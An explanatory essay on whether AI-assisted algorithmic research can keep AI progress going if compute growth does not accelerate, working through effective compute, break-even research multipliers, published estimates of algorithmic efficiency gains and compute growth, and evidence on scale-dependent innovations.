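# Whether faster algorithmic research can sustain AI progress when compute growth does not accelerate

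## The inputs to AI progress and what it means for compute not to accelerate

Progress in artificial intelligence comes mainly from developers using more computing power (compute) for their models and from researchers finding better algorithms, which yield a more capable model from the same compute. AI systems have begun to help with the search for algorithms. *Technical primer*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. So far, AI does far less to speed up the building of chip factories, power plants and data centres. Algorithmic research may therefore become many times faster while chips and data centres arrive no sooner than they otherwise would. The question is whether AI progress would then keep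 its present speed, accelerate or stall.

The question is complicated because compute is needed for research as well as for training models. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI systems that do research also need it to run. A shortage of chips can therefore hold back the research that might make up for the shortage.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer needs 3,000 chips for a month to train a model of a certain quality, and a year later a competitor with better methods gets the same quality from 1,000 chips in a month, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

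The example is close to the historical record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Estimates for the whole training process vary widely, from a 3.5-fold to a 10-fold reduction each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

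This section uses "algorithms" loosely. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use "software" to mean nearly everything except hardware: the model's architecture, the training method, data preparation, and scaffolding (programs around a model that let it use tools or work in several steps). Some software advances save compute, and others let a model do something no earlier model could. To measure both on one scale, they count a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's output of cognitive work as doubling efficiency would.

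Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency (*A*) multiplied by training compute (*T*). Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so with *A* tripling each year, effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold. This measure assumes that tripling algorithmic efficiency is worth exactly as much as tripling training compute. Analysts do not observe *A* directly. They usually infer it from the gain in capability that extra training compute does not explain, much as economists infer productivity growth from the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain.

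Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, Cunningham and colleagues find a gain of about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. Tripling compute therefore adds about seven points, whether the starting point is a small model or a very large one. The index rises steadily when effective compute multiplies by the same factor every year, and progress speeds up only when that factor increases. The algorithmic multiplier (*m*) measures AI's contribution as the number of times faster that algorithmic efficiency grows than it did before AI took part in research. With *m* = 2, an efficiency that used to triple in a year triples every six months, and so rises ninefold in a year.

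### Three uses of compute

Apart from serving customers, an AI company can use its compute to train the models it plans to release (training compute, *T*), test research ideas (experimental compute, *E*), or run AI systems that do research (research inference compute, *K*).

Final training runs are the best-known use of compute, but probably not the largest. Epoch AI estimated that they took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, broadly defined as training that did not directly shape a public product. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of models. A chip shortage would therefore limit experiments as well as the size of the next model.

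There is hardly any public information about research inference compute. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting by leading companies on how much of their research they have automated or how much compute AI-directed experiments receive. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. To grow that much, the share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so it could now be large or still quite small.

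Inference also explains why research labour can grow so much faster than hardware. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading system could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that within a few years the number would be many millions. This requires no new data centres. Eth and Davidson allow that the copies may be inefficient at first. If an AI system must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people.

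Cognitive labour (*L*) is all such thinking work, whether done by people or by AI systems. Labour and compute together make up research effort (*R*), the input to raising algorithmic efficiency. An hour of chip time can be used to run an experiment or to run an AI researcher that would design one, but not both.

### Growing, fixed and slowing compute

"Compute does not accelerate" can mean three different things, which debates often conflate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If this rate continues, compute is unaccelerated. AI has not raised its growth rate, but the stock still becomes enormous. If compute is slowing, it still grows, but by a smaller factor each year. If compute is fixed, the stock stays at today's level. The table's growth factors for the slowing case are invented for illustration.

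| Case | Growth factor in years 1, 2 and 3 | Stock after three years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaccelerated | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | about 36 |
| Slowing | 3.3, 2, 1.5 | about 10 |
| Fixed | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The main question is about compute that keeps growing but does not accelerate. Much of the theoretical literature instead assumes fixed compute, a stricter test, because this isolates what software can do alone. Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant for this reason, but they add that it probably won't stay constant in reality, which they think makes very rapid progress more likely than their analysis implies. If progress speeds up on a fixed stock of chips, it should do so all the more on a growing one. But if it stalls, we could conclude very little about a world with 36 times as many chips three years later.

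There are practical reasons to take seriously the pessimistic case, in which compute growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on further scaling. They also cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If compute growth did slow, better algorithms would have to make up for the lost growth before they could speed up AI progress overall.

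AI could also eventually speed up compute growth, because more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop too, but expect it to be slower than feedback through research. The assumption that compute growth does not accelerate excludes it.

### Substitutes and complements

How much a chip shortage matters depends on whether researchers can work around it. In a bakery, bakers and kneading machines are substitutes, because a bakery without a machine can hire another baker to knead by hand. But bakers can't replace an oven. Once the oven is full, hiring more bakers produces no more bread, so bakers and ovens are complements.

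Economists measure how output responds to an input with an elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. In a bakery with a half-empty oven, one per cent more bakers might produce 0.8 per cent more bread, an elasticity of 0.8. When the oven is full, the elasticity is zero. In AI research, cognitive labour corresponds to the bakers and experimental compute to the oven. Cunningham and colleagues describe a bottleneck as a fall in the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to AI capability as some other input runs short. An elasticity measured today, with plenty of spare experimental compute, may therefore be a poor guide to a period in which AI labour is a thousand times more abundant.

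A researcher with few chips can run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully, so research effort can partly substitute for compute. How much it can is an empirical question, and economists express the answer as a single number in a production function, the elasticity of substitution.

### From Good's argument to the 2025 exchange

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues quote this passage but dispute the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine does all the research, each new idea may be harder to discover than the last, or the research may have to wait for an input that the machine cannot produce.

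Sceptics of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI long pointed to hardware, since better chips take years to design and manufacture. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued that the loop might not need new hardware. They said AI that improves only AI software could speed up progress using the chips already installed, and called the result a software intelligence explosion.

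Epoch AI raised a different objection in a blog post, arguing that if labour and compute are complements in research, compute limits an acceleration that comes from software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quantified this argument. With compute fixed and moderate complementarity, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace of software progress to at most about 30 times its present level.

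A ceiling of thirty times on the pace of software progress rules out endless acceleration, as Epoch AI's objection implies it should. But people living through even a third of that pace would hardly call it a bottleneck. The two sides can agree on the number and still seem to disagree, because one is thinking of a speed that keeps rising and the other of a speed that is very high.

### A higher speed and a rising speed

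Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that keeps speeding up while every input from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute, stays fixed. A one-off speed-up does not qualify. If AI assistants make research three times faster and the gain stops there, progress is faster than before but no longer accelerates.

A toy model from Eth and Davidson illustrates the difference. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes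 only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and the third doubling takes a little over a month. Each interval is a quarter shorter than the last, so together they add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite, though physical limits would prevent this in reality. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, the interval stays at two months.

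Research gets harder in all three versions, but they differ in whether it gets harder faster than the workforce grows. The toy model also favors the optimistic view in one respect, because its researchers need chips only to run themselves, not to run experiments. The model therefore doesn't account for Epoch AI's objection.

Progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which full automation cuts the doubling time of AI software from about six months, their estimate of the present rate, to one month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows from the start. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year with no new hardware. They guess, very roughly, that this is similar to what AI now gains in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. Software would improve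 much less in the years after that.

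## How far faster algorithmic progress can offset unaccelerated compute

If AI systems double the speed of algorithmic research while training compute grows as before, overall AI progress speeds up by less than a factor of two, because only one of its two sources has changed. The overall speedup depends on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms.

Since capability depends on the logarithm of *A* × *T*, which is the sum of the two logarithms, the growth rates of *A* and *T* add up. Let g_A and g_T stand for those rates, each being the natural logarithm of the factor by which the quantity multiplies in a year. AI's help multiplies g_A by *m* and leaves g_T alone, so

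overall speed-up = (m·g_A + g_T) / (g_A + g_T)

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, their log growth rates are g_A = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and g_T = ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50, which add up to 2.60. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress (*m* = 2) raises the total to 2.20 + 1.50 = 3.70, so overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast. With *m* = 10, it is about 4.8 times as fast. At 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, progress rises from roughly 17 points a year to 24 with *m* = 2 and 81 with *m* = 10.

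The table shows the overall pace of AI progress as a multiple of the previous pace, first with compute growing as before and then with no growth in the size of training runs.

| *m* | Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Training compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

At *m* = 2, a freeze on training compute turns a modest acceleration into a slowdown, but at *m* = 10 it reduces the overall pace by only about an eighth. In the formula, each unit added to *m* adds another 0.42 to the overall pace, without limit, because algorithms supplied 42 per cent of the earlier growth (1.10 out of 2.60). Scarce chips can also slow progress by keeping *m* low, an effect the formula leaves out because it takes *m* as given. The formula also assumes that the improvements are there to find, which at *m* = 10 would mean a rise in algorithmic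 efficiency of about 59,000-fold in a single year.

### The break-even multiplier

If training compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to provide all the growth that used to come from both sources. That requires *m* = 1 + g_T/g_A, or about 2.4 at the rates above. If *m* were lower, AI progress would slow down even though research had sped up.

The break-even *m* depends heavily on how fast algorithms were already improving. If efficiency was rising tenfold a year, compute contributed a smaller share of total progress, and an *m* of about 1.7 offsets the loss of compute growth. If efficiency was rising only 1.5-fold a year, *m* must reach about 4.7. A partial slowdown in compute growth requires a smaller *m*. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency was tripling yearly, an *m* of 1.5 maintains the old pace.

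These multipliers have to last, because a laboratory that doubles its research output for one year and then finds improvements twice as hard to find is back at *m* = 1. *m* also differs from the productivity of an individual researcher. Staff at Anthropic have reported a fourfold gain in an engineer's output, but this would produce an *m* below 4 because labour is only one input to research.

### Multipliers in published forecasts

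Forecasters who estimate *m* mostly imagine a much more advanced stage of automation than today's. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which increases cognitive labour 900-fold. The paper estimates that software progress would then be between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. With *m* = 8 and a baseline in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year, overall progress would be about 4 times faster if training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, and 3.4 times faster if compute stops growing.

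Forethought splits past progress differently, half from software and half from compute, so its break-even is exactly 2. It also holds compute fixed, so fitting three years of ordinary AI progress into one year takes six years' worth of software progress. It applies the same conversion to a survey of five AI researchers, who thought the 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought doubles that mean to get a tenfold speed-up in software. If the respondents assumed compute would keep growing, the right figure is 9. This difference is small, but it matters more when the speed-up is smaller. An overall speed-up of 1.5 means *m* = 3 with compute fixed and *m* = 2 with compute still growing.

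The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a very fast transition to superhuman AI, relies on larger multipliers. Forethought reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote the scenario's research supplement, estimate a fivefold speed-up from an AI that surpasses the best human coders and a 417-fold speed-up from one that surpasses the best human researchers. They based these estimates on what abundant AI labour could do with limited compute, such as running smaller experiments, choosing experiments better and wasting less computing time. Both estimates therefore already include a reduction for scarce experimental compute.

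Forethought lists the two figures among estimates of how much faster *software* progress would become, so they are values of *m* and do not include any speed-up in building data centres. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, *m* = 5 speeds up AI progress by a factor of about 2.7. With *m* = 417 the factor is about 177, and it would still be about 176 if training compute stopped growing. The growth of training compute therefore matters little if the higher estimate is right, but it matters a lot if *m* is 2 or 3.

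### How fast algorithms have improved

The tripling in these examples comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text, and fitted a statistical model that relates a model's size, training data and date to how well it predicts text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms, as the 42 per cent share above would imply.

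Other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, cites a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a study that estimated threefold from the prices of open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The estimate in a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker is also close, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports it as threefold and Cunningham and colleagues report it as 3.5-fold.

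Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the Epoch AI paper behind the ECI, measures capability across many benchmarks rather than by how well models predict text. Its main method gives a sixfold yearly gain, and an ordinary regression gives twentyfold. A third method, directly comparing models with earlier ones that they match using less compute, gives about tenfold, with individual cases ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. This direct method can be badly wrong when two models are released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute, which works out to a 240-million-fold improvement per year.

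Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his numbers might change from day to day.

Part of the rise from three to ten comes from a wider definition. The 2024 figure covers only pretraining, whereas Ho's tenfold estimate covers all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Developers publish very little about the compute used in those stages, so this part of his estimate is the hardest to check. These studies also count better data as algorithmic progress, and Ho suspects better data accounts for most of the gain.

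One of Ho's earlier statistical models wrongly assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. A simpler comparison avoids the problem, though it rests on very few models. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far better on MMLU, a test of exam questions. Epoch AI compared that gain with the gains other GPT models made from extra compute, and estimated that algorithms improve two- to fivefold a year.

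Unlike the others, the highest estimate measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. For the lines from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute a year, and an average that Scher weighted by judgement is nearly 60-fold. Some lines run through only two or three models, and the slopes range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year.

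A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Scher published the analysis, objected that the result depended on two models notorious for using a great deal of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Two other objections remain. Later models may do well partly because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer a question, which offsets some of the compute saved in training. The commenter nonetheless forecast that the compute needed for one high score level would fall about 13-fold in the following year, and Scher also thought this quite likely.

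The last column of the table shows the multiplier needed to keep AI progress at its old pace if training compute, which had been growing 4.5-fold a year, stopped growing.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Stated range | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (recalculated on newer data) | 2.4 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3–3.5× | 2–40× | 2.2–2.4 |
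| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× | 1.7 |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (around a best guess of 20×) | 1.4–1.5 |

Progress in the formula means progress at the frontier, or how much more capable the best model becomes when developers find better methods and compute stays the same. Catching up is easier, partly because a developer can save a great deal of compute by training a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance for 3 per cent of the compute. But distillation depends on somebody having trained the larger model first, and repeating it doesn't move the frontier beyond the best of those models. Developers who are catching up also know from a rival's success that a goal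 is attainable, and often roughly how to reach it. Scher points out that frontier progress could in principle be faster than catching up, if extra compute has diminishing returns at the frontier. Still, break-evens of 1.4 or 1.5 look too optimistic if nobody trains a larger model.

That leaves figures between about 3 and 10, and a break-even between 1.7 and 2.4. The evidence is less certain than these ranges suggest. The recalculated range around the 2024 estimate alone, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, puts the break-even anywhere from 4.7 down to 1.4.

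Different measures of software progress are easy to mix up, as Forethought's simulation shows. It assumes that software initially doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year, and accounts for half of AI progress. But it puts the growth of effective compute, which combines software and hardware, at only about tenfold a year. These figures can't all describe training efficiency. The three-month doubling may include more efficient running of models and better scaffolding, which increase the amount of AI labour without raising *A* in the formula.

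### How fast compute is growing

The 4.5-fold figure for training compute is in the middle of several estimates. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models of all kinds, and Epoch AI later put the rate at 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For the leading language models, growth has been about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Few developers have disclosed their training compute since 2024, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

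The stock of chips grows more slowly. The 3.3-fold yearly rate from Epoch AI is an average since 2022, which includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds that it has risen about 2.5-fold a year since. If the computing power of chip sales grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of the stock gradually approaches that rate. This appears to be happening, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. Three more years at that pace would multiply the stock by about 18, half as much as growth of 3.3-fold a year would.

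Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips partly because training runs have lengthened, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. Runs longer than nine months make little economic sense because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and on the current trend runs would reach that length around 2027. Without further lengthening, training compute would grow 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold.

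Leading developers have also taken a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Together with xAI, they used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, so if the global stock stayed fixed, their compute could grow at most three- to fivefold. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and their training compute grows 4.5-fold, they would need all of the stock within two or three years, unless they cut back on experiments to make room for training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that, for scaling to continue, overall construction of computing capacity would have to accelerate.

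Growth in training compute could slow even if the chip stock keeps growing at its present rate. If training compute slowed to 2.6-fold growth a year, and algorithmic efficiency used to triple yearly, an *m* of 1.5 would be needed just to keep AI progress at its old pace. The slowdown would reduce the overall speed-up from 1.4 to 1.2 with *m* = 2, and from 4.8 to 4.6 with *m* = 10.

Compute for running AI researchers has grown faster than compute in general. By Epoch AI's measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that general capacity grew 2.6-fold. But customers also want that capacity, and their demand seems to be growing much faster than the supply.

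### Why AI research help reaches compute late

A better training method can run on every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design adds to the stock of compute only as factories make the new chips and operators install them. For example, Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin, its latest generation of chips, by the end of its July quarter, though it had begun shipping them by late 2026.

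Designing processors faster would also not relieve other shortages. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one unit) limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not. AI systems could help engineers plan a packaging line or a memory factory, but somebody would still have to build it, equip it and bring it up to full output.

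Compute growth also depends on electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, which would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 100 million H100 equivalents in two years. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed for each calculation, but a data centre that relies on a new power station can't run until the station is built.

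Money may be the hardest limit to raise quickly. Epoch AI notes that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending, with a smaller share from better hardware. Capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, and Epoch AI expects a faster build-out to require dramatic changes in the economy. Even if AI revenue eventually pays for the build-out, the revenue has to come before the construction.

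### Equal worth at every scale

In the formula, an algorithmic gain is the same size at every scale of training, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for the largest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against this. By its extrapolation, most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that give larger gains as training compute grows. If so, part of the measured g_A would result from growing compute and would shrink if compute stopped growing, and a break-even of 2.4 would be too low.

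## Whether algorithmic gains depend on growing compute

An algorithm can save more compute as training runs get bigger. In a hypothetical example, a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in proportion to C^-0.05 under an old training method and C^-0.06 under a new one, where *C* is the number of units of training compute. Matching the loss of a model trained with *C* units under the new method would take C^1.2 units under the old one, so the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^0.2. That factor is about 4 when *C* is a thousand and about 16 when *C* is a million.

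If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the saving rises by about 35 per cent a year, even though nobody has discovered anything since the new method. Anyone who compares each year's models with the old method will record that rise as algorithmic progress. If training compute stays at a thousand units, the saving stays at 4.

An innovation can need a lot of compute without needing compute to keep growing, so new discoveries still help during a freeze. For example, a developer whose compute stays at a million units gets the full factor of 16 as soon as it finds the better method, even if it finds it late.

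### Which innovations carried the gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models to find where past efficiency gains came from. They took a modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all present language models, and reverted its components to older versions one at a time. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than half. Reverting four of them together increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3, although multiplying their separate effects gives about 3.6.

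They then compared how fast loss falls as compute grows, using Transformers of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced after 2017. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found exponents of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with 2017-era components and 0.067 for the LSTM. Components added after 2017 thus barely changed the exponent, but the switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed it a lot. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. The advantage was 8-fold at a lenient performance threshold and 29-fold at a stricter one.

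The other scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 rule put most extra compute into model size, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases model size and training text in equal proportion. The old rule wasted little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas rather than by experiment.

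They extrapolated these results to 2023 compute levels, about 10^22 calculations. At that level, the switch to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, or about 3,360 in all. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the resulting rates for pretraining as about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The current version of the paper gives slightly lower rates of 2.1-fold a year at the frontier and roughly 1.3-fold a year (20-fold in a decade) for models trained with 10^16 calculations.

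Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 calculations, so the frontier rate depends on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent narrower or wider, the total saving could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than tuning Transformers, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

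Other evidence suggests that scale matters more than these figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, with a twofold saving in compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with scale. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10^22 calculations, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20.

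The growth rate of a scale-dependent gain depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with increasing compute. The design's efficiency grows 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

### Forecasts for a compute slowdown

Scarce compute could also slow algorithmic progress by limiting experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the effect on the task horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent's task horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

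The model has two equations, with *Y* for the horizon:

Y = F(A × T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, effective compute determines the horizon. In the second, the pace of algorithmic improvement depends on experimental compute (*E*) and the current level of algorithmic progress (*A*). A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder than the last, and λ describes how much extra experimental compute helps. The growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E* if *E* grows steadily, and falls towards zero if *E* stops growing.

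Because the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates in the past, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, agents would reach 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80 per cent reliability is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. The forecasts of agents' abilities extend the trend from 2019 to 2025, so the delays are more informative than the dates.

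As a check, the team examined two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, but flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. This check tests only the first equation. The second assumes that compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecast can't count as evidence against one.

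They also tried a version with human researchers as a second input, in which halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. That version assumes staff grow 1.6-fold a year, but AI labour could grow much faster. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, research labour growing about 7.5-fold a year would make up the whole loss under the same parameters. That result also depends on the form of the equation, which assumes that enough extra labour can always replace missing compute.

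### What the historical record cannot separate

The historical record doesn't show how much past algorithmic progress depended on compute, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and compute all grew together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year. Suppose staff grew 2.5-fold a year, experimental compute 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Two explanations would then fit the record equally well. Staff growth may have produced all the efficiency gains, with each extra 1 per cent of staff eventually adding 1.2 per cent to efficiency, or growth in experimental compute may have produced them all, with each extra 1 per cent of compute adding 0.73 per cent.

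If past efficiency gains came from staff, efficiency would continue to triple every year after compute stopped growing, as long as companies kept hiring at the same rate. If the gains came from experiments, they would slow towards a standstill despite that hiring. A third possible explanation is that the gains came from savings that depend on scale.

More elaborate statistics haven't resolved this question. The starting models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covered too narrow a range of training compute to show whether savings grow with scale. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), the source of the possible ninefold overstatement, describes a further difficulty that arises because developers choose how much data to train on. If those with small datasets tend to have unusually good methods, extra data looks less valuable than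 it is. A statistical model then attributes the difference to the passage of time, and it is counted as algorithmic progress.

Periods when one input grows and another doesn't are more informative. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is evidence against the idea that progress comes mainly from scaling up a few old innovations. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that progress depends on compute for experiments, because companies' total compute kept growing.

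### How much compute past innovations needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined more directly how much compute earlier innovations took to develop. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the number of calculations and the hardware speed used to develop each one. Developers limited to either eight H100 chips or the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, could still have produced half of them. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

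His figure counts innovations without weighting them by the size of their gains. If a couple of changes brought most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the half of innovations still possible under a compute cap could account for nearly all of the gain or very little of it. Developing a method can also take far less compute than benefiting from it. A team might invent something on eight chips that becomes useful only in a training run millions of times larger.

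Barnett also found that, among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. The world's stock of AI chips has grown faster, by a factor of 2.6 to 3.3 a year. If both trends continued, a developer whose compute kept pace with the stock could run more such projects every year, while one with fixed compute could run only half as many as the year before.

Researchers with little compute can also fail to recognize a good method. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested several known innovations on a small model. The ones they had classed as compute-dependent, which all change attention (the mechanism by which a Transformer relates words to one another), had no effect or slightly reduced performance. A team without access to larger runs might therefore have discarded them.

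Growing compute makes such methods easier to notice. Forethought considers a scenario in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. At today's scale, even a very bad Transformer implementation might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could hardly miss it.

### Data, post-training and inference

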